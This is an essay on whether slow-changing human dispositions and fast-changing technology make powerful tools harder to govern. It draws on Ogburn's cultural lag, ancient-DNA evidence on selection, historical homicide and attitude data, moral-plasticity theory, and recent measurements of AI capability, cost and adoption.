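# Slow-changing human nature, fast-changing technology, and the difficulty of governing powerful tools

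## What exactly is being claimed, and who has claimed it?

For about a century, writers on science and society have argued that people change far more slowly than their tools, and that this makes powerful technologies hard to govern. The best-known version comes from the biologist Edward O. Wilson. On 9 September 2009, he appeared at Harvard with James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, and the moderator asked whether humanity would solve the crises of the next hundred years. Wilson answered yes, "if we are honest and smart". Harvard Magazine's *James Watson and Edward O. Wilson* reports him saying that the obstacle was that "we have paleolithic emotions; medieval institutions; and god-like technology", a combination he called terrifically dangerous. Whitney's *Scientists Recount Their Shared Pasts*, a report for Harvard's student newspaper, quotes him as saying "Middle Age institutions"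 and gives the context as climate change and the loss of biodiversity.

The line makes several claims. "Paleolithic emotions" is the biological claim that the feelings that move people took shape in the Stone Age and have changed little since. "Medieval institutions" is the historical claim that the bodies through which people decide and act together are centuries out of date. Wilson seems to have meant something fairly narrow by "institutions". When he repeated the line to Hymas (2014), in *A Star Wars civilization with Stone Age emotions*, he described them as "most notably, the churches", where a reader today might think first of parliaments and courts. "God-like technology" is a claim about how much tools can do, not how fast they improve. A fourth claim is that the combination of all three is dangerous, and most of the argument is about that one.

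### Earlier versions

The sociologist William Fielding Ogburn had already distinguished two of the elements in Wilson's line. In *Social Change*, Ogburn (1922) called the psychological equipment that people inherit "original nature" and everything they make, learn and hand on "culture". He thought people were biologically the same as in the late ice age while their culture had become vastly different, and he described the resulting problem in popular terms as one of "cave men trying to live in a modern city".

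Ogburn's more famous idea, cultural lag, is the delay with which customs, beliefs and institutions adjust to material change. Both the part that changes first and the part that lags belong to culture, so the idea doesn't concern cave men. His first example was American forests. Early settlers had more trees than they needed, so clearing them made sense. By some years after the Civil War, the population and its industries had grown enough that the practice no longer made sense, but Ogburn found no sizable conservation movement before about 1904. He put the lag at a quarter of a century or more.

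He then discussed industrial accidents in more detail. By one estimate, American industry had about 25,000 deaths in 1913 and 700,000 injuries that disabled someone for at least four weeks. The law still dated from an age of hand tools, and an injured worker who could not reach a settlement had to sue the employer. In Illinois, only 53 per cent of the injured workers who received compensation got it within two years. The states eventually passed workmen's compensation acts, which made payment almost automatic.

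Ogburn admitted that he could not say exactly when either lag began or ended. These dates are hard to fix because deciding when a custom should have changed requires a judgement about which customs are good. Osborne's thesis, *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist*, finds the hypothesis unsound partly because it presumes a direction of progress and because there is no settled way to measure the delay. The term has survived a century of such criticism, and it is still a convenient name for cases like the compensation laws, where few people would dispute what the improvement was.

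Two years after Ogburn, the philosopher Bertrand Russell replied to a hopeful essay on science by the biologist J. B. S. Haldane. His reply, *Icarus or The Future of Science* (1924), compared people to dogs, which overeat because they still have the fierce hunger wolves need to survive, even though they are now well fed. Russell argued that science had similarly upset the balance between human instincts and circumstances, but that the instincts in question were power and rivalry. "Over-eating is not a serious danger, but over-fighting is," he wrote. He added that the new power would serve the passions of groups, chiefly hatred of other groups, as directed by those groups' existing rulers.

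Albert Einstein went further and argued that human survival was at stake. In a telegram to prominent Americans, which Today in Science History dates to 24 May 1946, he wrote that "the unleashed power of the atom has changed everything save our modes of thinking" and that catastrophe would follow. People can learn new modes of thinking, and he plainly believed this, since the committee of atomic scientists he chaired was asking for $200,000 to educate the public, as Time's *Science* reported. He was less clear about where the fault lay. Vision's *Wanted* quotes an interview from the following month in which he said that the defence against the bomb lay in "law and order" and that the real problem was in human minds and hearts.

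The philosopher Hans Jonas, in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), added that ethics itself had fallen behind. Traditional morality dealt with people near at hand, but technologies whose effects reach distant generations called for duties it had never contained. Coyne (2018), in *An Unfit Future*, rejects a reading of Jonas on which the real danger is the misuse of technology. Coyne's point is relevant to this whole tradition, in which only Russell gives ill will a leading role, and he attributes it to rulers. Wilson's remark and Ogburn's example of the forests involve no ill will. The lone attacker or small group with a terrible new weapon, so prominent in present-day discussion, comes from a different argument that people have since combined with this one.

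### Three terms, and three things that might lag

Human nature means the psychological dispositions that are common among humans and persist across cultures. It includes the normal variation in those dispositions, so it covers the few people in any large population who are unusually cruel or unusually kind. It is close to Ogburn's "original nature" and differs from behaviour, which also depends on circumstances, so the same temper can lead to a duel in one century and a lawsuit in another. Governance means the laws, agreements, norms and enforcement by which a society steers how a technology is built and used.

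A bad actor is a person or group that intends to harm others, such as a poisoner or a government that plans a massacre. The term doesn't cover an engineer who skips a safety check or a firm that pollutes because clean production costs more, however much damage they do.

"We have not kept up with our technology" can mean at least three things. Our inherited dispositions, our moral norms, or our institutions may be lagging behind, and the remedy depends on which.

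If institutions lag behind technology, a legislature or a treaty conference can in principle close the gap. Compensation for injured workers is a clear example. The states changed the rule about who pays, and workers received the money without employers having to become kinder. Lawyers and policy scholars call this institutional delay the pacing problem.

If norms are what lag, a statute may come too early or go unenforced, and the work is mostly persuasion and teaching. American forestry needed both law and persuasion. Ogburn describes books and magazine articles on conservation appearing in the same years that Theodore Roosevelt's administration withdrew large areas of forest from public entry. Einstein's fund tried to change norms and beliefs. Wilson proposed something similar when he told his Harvard audience that people would stand on thin ground until they had answered rationally where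 they come from and who they are.

Lagging dispositions are a much harder case, and Ogburn considered three ways to deal with them. He thought changing what people inherit was almost impossible for the time being. Religion and morals had long shaped people to fit their society within a single lifetime, often successfully, but he thought that past a certain point this caused strain and mental illness. The third option was to reshape culture to suit people as they are, but he doubted that anyone controls culture so freely. He ended by recommending work on the particular places where people and culture fit worst.

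Russell imagined a secret society of physiologists who would inject the world's rulers to make them benevolent, but he saw that the physiologists would need to be benevolent already. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have since argued seriously for research into biomedical ways of improving moral character.

A mistaken diagnosis therefore leads to the wrong remedy. Someone who blames Stone Age emotions for a gap in liability law will ask for better people when a better law would be enough. It is just as possible for reformers to make the opposite mistake and keep redrafting a treaty that no government wants to obey. The slogan also leaves out the possibility that human dispositions could lag behind technology forever without much harm, as long as norms and institutions made up for them.

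### The gap claim

The gap claim is that the difference in speed between technical change and change in human nature makes powerful technologies harder to govern. Written out as an argument, it needs four premises:

1. The power of technology grows fast, over years or decades.
2. Human dispositions change slowly, over centuries or longer.
3. Governing powerful technology well depends on those dispositions.
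4. Nothing else, such as better institutions, new norms or protective technology, fully compensates.

Wilson's sentence contains a form of the first two premises. His phrase "medieval institutions" is part of premise 4, because institutions are the most obvious thing that might compensate, and he thought they were out of date too. Premise 3 is usually left unstated, as it is here, but the argument needs it because a difference in speed is not harmful by itself. Human hearing has presumably not changed since the gramophone was invented, and that has not made recorded music hard to govern. Ogburn made the same point against the cave-man theory. He argued that one inherited psychology might function equally well in a thousand different cultures, so the distance between ancient and modern life does not by itself establish a bad fit.

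Premise 3 also has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, dispositions have some influence on how well people govern, which hardly anyone would deny. On the strong reading, governing powerful tools well requires traits that people commonly lack, such as concern for strangers or patience over several decades. The argument works only if something near the strong reading is true, because if ordinary human dispositions were good enough, it would not matter that they stay the same.

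The conclusion, however, is only that powerful tools are harder to govern, not that they are ungovernable, so premise 4 requires only that compensation be incomplete. A defender of the gap claim can grant that courts, treaties and inspectors do a great deal of good. An opponent has to show that they make up the whole shortfall or that there was no shortfall to begin with.

### The bad-actor claim

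The second claim is that people or groups who mean harm gain disproportionately from new tools. For this to be true, a new tool must add more to what they can do than to what others can do, including what others can do to stop them. Criminals use telephones, but that is little evidence for the claim, because the police and everyone else use them too. The increase in what a person can do with a tool, compared with what the same person could do without it, is often called uplift.

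Russell, by contrast, held that science lets the holders of power carry out their purposes more fully, so whether it does good or harm depends on those purposes. On his account, people who are already strong gain the most. The present-day claim is usually that the weak and the few gain the most. Its most developed form is Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world" hypothesis, about inventions that might put mass destruction within their reach. The two accounts could both be right about different technologies.

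Neither the gap claim nor the bad-actor claim implies the other. Ogburn mentions in passing a hunting people that adopts the gun and kills off its own food supply. Their appetites and foresight have not changed, but the gun is many times deadlier to game than their old weapon, and no custom of restraint develops in time. The gap claim is therefore true of them. If every hunter carries the same gun, a murderous one has no advantage over the neighbours he might attack. The bad-actor claim is then false, but the hunters still wipe out the herd without meaning any harm.

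In the reverse case, a hypothetical country has patient, public-spirited citizens and a parliament that revises its computer-crime law every month, so neither human nature nor law lags behind technology. One malicious programmer can still spend a week writing a virus that thousands of organisations must each pay to keep out. He gains more from the computer than his victims do, and he still would if human nature improved for everyone except him. The problem comes from the relative resources needed for attack and defence, not from a difference in speed.

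The two cases also need different remedies. The hunters need a limit on the kill that binds all of them, and searching for a wicked hunter would waste their time. The country with the virus needs better locks and better detectives, and further improving the average citizen would help very little.

The questions that follow test premise 2 first, using genetics and the long record of human violence and cooperation. They then cover premise 1 and the speed at which rules change, premise 3 and the particular dispositions it might refer to, and premise 4 and the record of institutions. The bad-actor claim has its own theory and history of attacks and crimes, and artificial intelligence provides recent evidence on both claims.

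## How fast does human nature change?

Premise 2 of the gap claim holds that human dispositions change over centuries or longer. People who reject it often cite the end of legal slavery or the spread of human rights. Those changes were quick by historical standards, but they were changes in law, belief and behaviour, and people with the genes of the year 1500 could have made them. Genetic change is a separate question, and there is a formula for it.

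### The breeder's equation

Plant and animal breeders use a short equation to predict how far one generation of selection will move the average of a trait:

R = h²S

S, the selection differential, is the trait's average among those who become parents, counting each parent once per child, minus the average of their whole generation. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation in the trait that comes from the kind of genetic differences parents pass on directly. R, the response, is the children's average minus the average of their parents' generation.

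Suppose psychologists score patience on a scale with a standard deviation of 15 points, so that about two-thirds of people fall within 15 points of the average. Suppose also that its heritability is 0.4, a fairly ordinary figure for a personality trait in twin studies, and that patient people have slightly more children, giving a selection differential, S, of 0.05 standard deviations, or 0.75 points. The change per generation, R, is then 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 standard deviations, or 0.3 points. At that rate, average patience would take 50 generations to rise by one standard deviation, or about 1,400 years if a generation lasts 28. Someone of the old average patience would then be less patient than 84 per cent of the population.

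The equation allows for rapid change. If only the most patient tenth of people had children, S would be about 1.75, and average patience could rise by a full standard deviation within two generations. Human evolution is slow because differences in temperament usually have little effect on how many children people have, and because the effect has to stay in the same direction for change to accumulate. If patient people have more children in one century and impatient people have more in the next, the gain disappears.

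The equation also assumes that the environment stays the same. When the environment changes, even a highly heritable trait can change quickly. The heritability of height is well above 0.4, yet average height in many countries rose by several centimetres during the twentieth century because children ate better and fell ill less often.

### Evolution since the Stone Age

In 2007 the anthropologist John Hawks and four colleagues argued that natural selection in humans had sped up since the Stone Age, whereas the phrase "paleolithic emotions" suggests that it more or less stopped then. When a useful variant of a gene spreads quickly, a long stretch of neighbouring DNA spreads with it, because the shuffling in each generation has had little time to break the stretch up. A long intact stretch around a common variant is therefore a sign of recent selection, and Hawks and his colleagues found a great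 many of them in DNA from living people. If selection had run at that rate since the human and chimpanzee lines separated, the two species would differ at far more places in their DNA than they do, so the rate must have risen. They attributed much of the rise to population growth, because a larger population produces more mutations, including more useful ones.

Inferring past selection from living people is indirect, but a Harvard team has since measured it in ancient DNA. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) analysed DNA from 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East, spanning 18,000 years, and from 6,438 modern people. An earlier version, Akbari, Barton and colleagues' *Pervasive findings of directional selection realize the promise of ancient DNA* (2024), used DNA from 8,433 ancient people.

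Migration is the main difficulty in such work. Farmers moved into Europe from the Near East, and herders from the steppe came later. If the newcomers carried a variant more often than the locals did, it became more common in Europe even if it didn't help anyone survive. The team therefore estimated how closely the people were related to one another. For each variant, they then tested whether knowing when people lived helped predict its frequency better than relatedness alone. A steady trend that relatedness can't explain is a sign of directional selection, which makes a variant more or less common over many generations.

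They found 479 regions of the genome that they judged more than 99 per cent likely to have been under selection. No earlier study of ancient DNA had reported more than 21. One variant that greatly raises the risk of coeliac disease rose from almost zero to about 20 per cent of gene copies in 4,000 years, presumably because it protected against some infection. Another, which makes people with two copies very vulnerable to tuberculosis, rose to about 9 per cent by 3,000 years ago and has since fallen to about 3 per cent. Selection evidently can't be relied on to continue in one direction for 50 generations, as it does in the patience example.

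In *How human evolution has been speeding up*, Hawks welcomes the result as confirmation of his group's model. The result supports the acceleration, but it fits less well with his group's explanation that new mutations in a growing population caused it. Akbari and colleagues estimate that roughly two-thirds of the favoured variants were already old when selection began to favour them, so new mutations can account for at most the remaining third. A change in how people lived more likely explains the selection on older variants, and Akbari's team did find that selection on immune traits intensified in the Bronze Age, when people lived in larger populations and closer to their animals.

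The disputed results concern behaviour. For each of several hundred traits, the team computed a polygenic score, a sum of a person's genetic variants, each weighted by how strongly it is associated with the trait in people alive today. Over ten thousand years, the average score rose by 0.74 standard deviations for intelligence test performance, 0.63 for years of schooling and 1.12 for household income. The average score for schizophrenia fell by 0.74.

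Similar findings have been wrong before. Geneticists once reported strong selection for height in Europe, but later work traced much of the signal to differences between populations that the earlier studies hadn't properly corrected for. Akbari and colleagues also found an enormous height signal when they left out their correction, and it vanished when they restored it. They repeated the schooling test with effect sizes from East Asian studies, which can't share the same flaw, and the signal survived. The signal was much weaker in studies that compare members of the same family to isolate the effect of a person's own genes. Chance would produce a signal that strong about one time in forty. The small size of those studies may fully explain the weaker signal, but the true effect could also be smaller than the headline figures.

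Even if the signals are all real, nobody knows what selection was favouring. Asked about the causes, Akbari told Zimmer (2026) of the New York Times, "My short answer is, I don't know." Some of the variants are linked today to schooling and household income, neither of which existed in Neolithic Europe. The variants linked to more schooling also overlap heavily with variants that lower the risk factors for diabetes, so their advantage may have had more to do with diet than with cognition. Variants linked to smoking became rarer too, although Europeans have smoked tobacco for only about 460 years (Zimmer, 2026).

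The pace of change matters more to the gap claim than the list of traits. The fastest of these behavioural shifts, 1.12 standard deviations in ten thousand years, is about 0.003 per generation, less than a sixth of the rate in the patience example. This comparison is rough, because a standard deviation of a score isn't the same as a standard deviation of the trait. The three behavioural trends also faded about 2,000 years ago, and in Iceland over the past century selection has run against the variants associated with schooling. None of the twelve traits the team singles out measures aggression, trust or loyalty to a group. Human evolution has therefore continued, and faster than most people supposed, but none of this evidence suggests that it could change a population's temperament within the lifetime of a parliament.

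### Homicide and attitudes

Behaviour has changed far more quickly. In 2003 the criminologist Manuel Eisner published European homicide rates going back to the thirteenth century, which he had assembled from local studies. The average rate was about 32 killings per 100,000 people a year in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, 41 in the fifteenth, 19 in the sixteenth, 11 in the seventeenth, about 3 in the eighteenth and 1.4 in the twentieth.

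The early homicide rates are uncertain. They come from coroners' rolls and court records that survive for only some towns and counties, and historians often have to guess how many people lived there. If the guess is too low, the rate comes out too high. Part of the decline also reflects better medicine rather than less violence, since many medieval victims died of wounds that a modern surgeon could treat. Some killings never reached a court, however, which makes the early rates too low. The errors would have to be huge, and nearly all in one direction, to account for a twentyfold decline that appears in several countries.

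Genetic change could explain much of the decline, because a small shift in a population's average readiness to kill can greatly change the number of people at the extreme. Suppose that this readiness follows a bell curve and that only people beyond some fixed point on it kill. Cutting the rate from 32 to 1.4 then takes a shift of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Selection at the pace of the patience example would bring the rate down to about 6 in the 600 years or so between the two figures. In 2015 the anthropologists Peter Frost and Henry Harpending proposed something like this, arguing that late medieval courts made the population more peaceful by executing so many violent men in each generation.

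But selection at the pace of the fastest behavioural trend in the ancient DNA would only lower the homicide rate from 32 to about 25. Homicide has also changed too quickly for selection, which takes centuries, to explain. In much of western Europe it rose from the 1960s to the early 1990s and then fell again, within about one generation. The usual explanations are about circumstances: rulers who suppressed private feuds, courts that offered another way to settle a quarrel, and, in the sociologist Norbert Elias's account, a gradual training in self-control. Frost and Harpending may still have identified a small contribution to the long decline.

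Attitudes can change even faster. The polling firm Gallup has asked Americans since 1958 whether they approve of marriage between black and white people. Approval was 4 per cent that year, first reached a majority in the 1990s, and was 94 per cent by 2021. By the same bell-curve reasoning, this is a shift of about 3.3 standard deviations in 63 years, which would take about 4,600 years of selection at the pace in the patience example.

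Gallup changed the wording of the question over the years, and some people who disapprove no longer tell an interviewer so. People can also approve of other people's marriages without giving anything up, and still be quite prejudiced in other ways. Much of the change came from older respondents dying and younger ones taking their place, so individual minds changed less than the total suggests. Even if we discount the figure heavily, genes can't explain the change that remains. The law changed first, when the Supreme Court struck down the remaining state bans on interracial marriage in 1967. Only about a fifth of Americans approved of such marriages at the time.

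Not every norm changes this quickly. Southern whites in the United States have long been more willing than northerners to answer an insult with violence, and some psychologists trace the difference to the herding families who settled the South. A herder with no police nearby could lose everything to thieves, so a reputation for violence was useful. The code of honour has persisted for generations after the arrival of police removed the need for it. This is a cultural lag in Ogburn's sense, and it can be explained without any genetic difference.

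### How one inherited psychology can produce two moralities

If genes changed so little while behaviour changed so much, the inherited psychology must allow both the old behaviour and the new. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell propose an explanation of how it does. They distinguish exclusive morality, which gives full consideration only to members of one's own group, from inclusive morality, which extends it to outsiders and in some cases to animals. They deny that people are "hard-wired" for exclusive morality.

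Some species of water flea grow spines and a helmet, but only if they detect chemical traces of predators in the water when young. The armour protects them from predators but makes them slower and hungrier, so fleas that grow it only when they need it do better than fleas that always or never grow it. Biologists call a trait like this adaptively plastic. Applied to people, adaptive plasticity means that the same inherited psychology can develop differently in different environments.

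On this account, hostility to outsiders is the human equivalent of armour. It protected early people from raids, rivals for food and unfamiliar diseases, but it also deprived them of trade, marriage partners and allies in war. Because prehistoric groups faced both danger and opportunity, selection favoured people who could adjust to either. A child who grows up amid signs of threat from other groups, such as violence, scarcity or infection, tends to develop an exclusive morality. Beliefs also count as signs, because humans learn about danger from what others tell them. Where these signs are absent, the exclusive response stays weak and an inclusive morality can develop.

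Moral concern for outsiders doesn't develop automatically. Buchanan and Powell think people need some incentive to deal fairly with strangers, which markets often supply, and the habit of examining and revising their own norms. They also say this concern is a matter of degree, since a society can be generous to foreigners and harsh to a minority at home. They grant that favouring one's own side is older and less variable than hating the other side, so some favouritism may always remain.

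Some of Buchanan and Powell's best evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money with a stranger, and neither gets anything if the stranger refuses. Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran versions of the game in many societies and found that people made much fairer offers in places with well-developed markets than in places without them. Buchanan and Powell also cite a correlation, across cultures, between the burden of infectious disease and attachment to one's own group. Neither finding establishes what causes what. People who already trusted strangers may have been the ones who built markets, and countries with a lot of disease also tend to be poor and badly governed, either of which could make people wary. But the evidence does show quite well that the treatment of strangers varies a great deal with circumstances, which is enough to refute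 the hard-wired view.

The philosopher Ellen Clarke (2019) notes in *The Space Between* that a water flea can grow its armour only during a short period early in life and cannot change it afterwards. If people are like the flea, a safer society will produce more inclusive adults only after a generation has grown up in it, and a frightened society will take about as long to produce less inclusive ones. If people can respond throughout life, as Clarke suspects, either change could happen within a few years. Buchanan and Powell describe adjustment both within and across generations, and they admit that nobody knows the precise mechanism.

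### Does safety come too late?

Persson and Savulescu accept this explanation but think it is incomplete. Buchanan and Powell treat human altruism as fundamentally parochial. On the evolutionary account, when conditions are good, people have a reason to cooperate with outsiders from whom they can gain something, but no reason to care about those who have nothing to offer, such as severely disabled strangers or people not yet born. Fully inclusive morality covers these people too, so Persson and Savulescu conclude that the theory, taken strictly, rules out the inclusive morality it is meant to explain.

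Buchanan and Powell answer that people can examine a norm and extend it for reasons that have nothing to do with advantage. The abolitionists asked what it was like to be a slave, and many people who gained nothing from abolition found they couldn't dismiss the question. Gibbard, in a review of *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, finds this convincing as history but points out that the book doesn't explain why some moral arguments catch on and others fail. Persson and Savulescu therefore identify a real gap in the explanation, but the gap isn't evidence that people can't extend norms this way, and many plainly do.

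The two sides disagree less about how flexible moral attitudes are than their dispute suggests. Buchanan and Powell object that Persson and Savulescu's case for biomedical improvement treats these attitudes as fixed by biology. Persson and Savulescu reply that they think moral attitudes are more open to argument and culture than Buchanan and Powell do.

Hanno Sauer raises a more practical objection. Buchanan and Powell call inclusive morality a "luxury good", meaning that it spreads widely and lasts only where people have escaped the harshest conditions. In *Butchering Benevolence*, Sauer (2019) replies that this concedes the pessimists' case, because the societies that most need people to treat outsiders decently are poor and violent, and the theory implies that people there are least able to do it. For example, cities make people more liberal, but a large and prosperous city can exist only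 where most of the fighting between groups has already stopped.

Sauer proposes two ways out of this circle. One is to work on emotions such as disgust, which he thinks are easier to redirect than sympathy is to extend. The other is to use institutions that get people to cooperate whatever they feel about each other. The homicide figures partly support him. The rate had fallen from about 40 to about 3 by the eighteenth century, when most Europeans were still poor by any modern standard and epidemics were common. Refraining from killing a neighbour demands less than caring about a foreigner, so the decline doesn't refute the luxury-good hypothesis. But it shows that some of the gains that matter most for living together can come before safety and wealth, and may help to produce the safety that wider sympathy needs.

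### How much does anyone know about the Stone Age mind?

Both the gap claim and Buchanan and Powell's theory draw on the idea of evolutionary mismatch. A mismatched trait worked well in the conditions where it evolved but works badly now, like the hunger of Russell's overfed dogs. Critics mainly object that we know very little about the conditions in which human psychology evolved, and that people are so flexible that a "Stone Age mind" may not be a useful description of anything.

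Clarke presses the first complaint. Bones and footprints show how people walked, but neither they nor ancient DNA directly show what she calls "ancient dreams and desires". Scholars fill the gap with stories chosen partly to suit their own values. The standard account, in which women barely appear, explains morality as an adaptation that helped men hunt large animals and fight other tribes. Clarke offers alternatives, including that morality is entirely cultural in origin. She says the same evidence would fit these, but doesn't claim that they are true.

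Buchanan and Powell's discussion relies on long chains of inference. Humans are equally closely related to chimpanzees, which raid and kill their neighbours, and to bonobos, which mostly don't. To decide which of them early humans resembled, Buchanan and Powell use the bonobo's small teeth and short face. Domesticated animals have similar features, so bonobos probably became peaceful after the two apes separated, and the common ancestor was probably more like a chimpanzee. This argument is clever and may well be right, but it relies heavily on the evidence from teeth. Buchanan and Powell also consider a different history, in which the first humans lived in tiny family groups and were friendly to everyone they met, and conclude that their argument would still hold.

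The best reply to Clarke is that most of what matters can be checked in the present. Doctors can establish that people eat too much cheap sugar without knowing what anyone ate 50,000 years ago. Similarly, psychologists can divide volunteers into arbitrary groups and watch them start to favour their own. This bias appears across cultures and in children of about three. That doesn't prove the bias is innate, because children that age have already been exposed to culture, but premise 2 only requires that the disposition is widespread and persistent. If the bias were a very old piece of culture that every society passes on, the premise would lose its biological support but still be close to true.

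The reply doesn't justify every argument from the Stone Age. Someone who argues that people must have a certain disposition because it would have been useful on the savannah is relying on the part of the story that nobody can check. Evidence for the disposition has to come from living people, and the argument about the savannah then adds little beyond a guess at the cause.

The other objection, flexibility, is a good one against the slogan but a weak one against premise 2. Water fleas are flexible too, but they inherit the rule that links predators to armour and can't choose a different one. If Buchanan and Powell are right, people inherit a rule that links threat to exclusion. Their behaviour can change in a decade, but changing the rule would take selection, at the rates described above, or direct intervention in human biology.

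### How quickly gains can be lost

A response that depends on conditions can reverse when the conditions do. Buchanan and Powell expect inclusive gains to erode if hardship returns, or if enough people come to believe that it has. The second route is much faster, because a government can spread that belief in a few years, even without real hardship.

They point to several features of ordinary psychology that encourage fear of outsiders. In a dangerous world, trusting a hostile stranger could be fatal, while avoiding a friendly one only meant losing a chance to trade, so selection would have favoured people who erred towards suspicion. People also generalise from one outsider's bad behaviour to the whole group, but don't do the same with good behaviour. The fear can then become self-fulfilling. If one group arms itself against an imagined enemy, the other sees the weapons and arms too, and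 each side soon has real evidence that it was right.

Nazi Germany is the clearest case. Jews had enjoyed legal equality throughout the country since 1871. The Nuremberg Laws took away their citizenship in 1935, two years after Hitler came to power, and by 1941 the state was murdering them on a vast scale. Buchanan and Powell describe a manual that told schoolteachers to teach that the Golden Rule applied only to racial comrades. Propaganda compared Jews to bacilli and plague-carrying rats, which cast them as a source of infection as well as insulting them. Buchanan and Powell infer that most Germans already believed that human beings as such deserve some consideration, because otherwise nobody would have needed to persuade them that Jews were something else.

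The gains, by contrast, may have taken much longer than they appear to. Brownstein and Kelly (2019), reviewing *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, argue that the abolition of slavery and the human rights movement seem sudden only because people forget what came before. Both depended on norms, informal institutions and knowledge that earlier societies had built up over a very long time. If that is right, the fastest moral gains come at the end of a slow process, and a society that loses what was built up earlier can't quickly make those gains again.

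But gains aren't always lost quickly. American approval of interracial marriage has kept rising through recessions, wars and terrorist attacks, and when the European homicide rate rose in the late twentieth century, it stayed far below its medieval level. Gains seem to last better when they have become ordinary habits than when they depend on goodwill towards a group that politicians have reasons to attack. This is a guess from a handful of cases, and no theory predicts which gains will last.

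Premise 2 therefore holds, but in a narrower form than Wilson's phrase suggests. The inherited part of human nature changes slowly, over many centuries at the least, but what people do with it can change within a generation, for better or worse. This makes the gap claim less gloomy in one respect, because people have become far less violent even though inherited traits change slowly. It makes the claim gloomier in another, because governments often have to negotiate limits on a dangerous weapon while each side fears the other, and on Buchanan and Powell's theory, fear is what makes people least willing to consider outsiders.

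## How fast is technology moving, and how far behind are the rules?

If inherited dispositions hardly change in a lifetime, almost any technical progress will outpace them. Laws and customs change faster than dispositions do, so whether they keep up depends on how fast technology moves. People who say technology moves fast may mean any of four things.

Invention, capability, spread and access can move at very different speeds. Invention is the arrival of new ideas, such as the transistor. Capability is what the best existing version of a technology can do. Spread, which economists call diffusion, is how many people and firms use a technology and for how much of their work. Access is how much money and skill somebody needs to obtain a given capability. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound in the 1970s, but supersonic travel never spread. Reading a human genome cost roughly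 $100 million in 2001 and well under $1,000 twenty years later.

For dangerous uses, what a technology can do and how much access costs matter most. A poisoner needs one method that works and that he can afford, whether or not the chemical industry has adopted it. How widely a technology has spread matters more for wages and for harms that come from millions of ordinary users, such as pollution from cars.

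### Is technology accelerating?

Engineers have doubled the density of transistors on a chip about every two years for half a century. Each doubling adds as many transistors as all the earlier ones put together, so the absolute gains keep growing. But the growth rate, about 35 per cent a year, has stayed roughly the same. People who call technology "accelerating" often mean these growing gains, and leave readers to assume that the growth rate is rising too.

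Even a constant growth rate takes more and more work. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple identity:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

Doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Density still grows at nearly the same rate, so each researcher contributes about an eighteenth as much, a fall of nearly 7 per cent a year. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in the other industries, products and firms they examined.

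This is good evidence against the idea that invention speeds up by itself, but weaker evidence that dangerous technologies will slow down, because companies hired the extra researchers and the chips improved. Software that can do research might also provide the extra effort that further progress needs. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) suggests that completely automating science could make progress extremely rapid, and that governments would then find it even harder to keep up.

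### What the AI measurements show

The best-known measure of AI capability comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR estimates how long skilled people need for each task in a large set, mostly software tasks, and then gives the tasks to the models. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds on half the tasks.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the time horizon at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In spring 2026 METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The January figures imply that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. METR then corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth. Later estimates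 by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months, which is still an eightfold increase a year.

A model with a 16-hour horizon fails half of the tasks of that length, and METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, so the figure doesn't mean that the model can replace an employee for two working days. A success rate of one in two would be useless in a hospital, though it might suit a thief who can keep trying without consequences. METR also considers values above 16 hours unreliable because its test set has too few long tasks, so the measure can no longer separate the strongest models.

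Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines many tests into one Capabilities Index. On this index GPT-4 scored about 126, GPT-5 150 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, 167. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. A later estimate puts the rise at 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026. On this evidence AI progress sped up once, in 2024, and has been fast and fairly steady since. However, the index's scale is arbitrary, and the same progress could look like a curve on another scale.

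Costs have also fallen quickly. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) estimates that anything AI can do at high cost becomes about ten times cheaper within a year, as software grows more efficient and computing costs fall. That may be cautious, since Epoch AI reported in 2025 that the price of reaching a given score on a test had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test. At Ball's rate, a capability that costs $10 million today, within the budget of a government laboratory, would cost $10,000 in three years, which an individual with savings could afford.

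Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make access easier still. A company can close the account of a customer who misuses its service, but it can't recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Ball points out that anyone who has the file can often remove the model's safeguards with very little computing power. Governments therefore have roughly as much warning as it takes open models to catch up with the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimated this delay at about a year in 2024 and at about three months on average in October 2025.

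The delay may have grown since then. In late September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the Intelligence Index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis with 58 points. Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 for its new open model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which it said was ahead of its open rivals. Points don't convert directly into months, but a gap of about 12 points is substantial on an index where the two leading models had scored 53 at the start of that month.

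### How quickly people and firms adopt AI

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that fast progress in AI capability is a poor guide to how fast society will change. In a guide to their essay AI as Normal Technology, they argue that AI has its effects, good and bad, when people deploy it, and that deployment takes many steps. Developers have to turn a model into a useful product. Users have to learn what it's good for, and organisations and laws may then have to change around it. Each step can only happen so fast, however capable the model is. American air traffic control, for example, still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though everyone involved knows the drawbacks.

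*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports, from a Census Bureau survey, that 18 per cent of American firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Of those, 57 per cent used it in three functions or fewer, and only 2 per cent of firms reported cutting jobs because of it.

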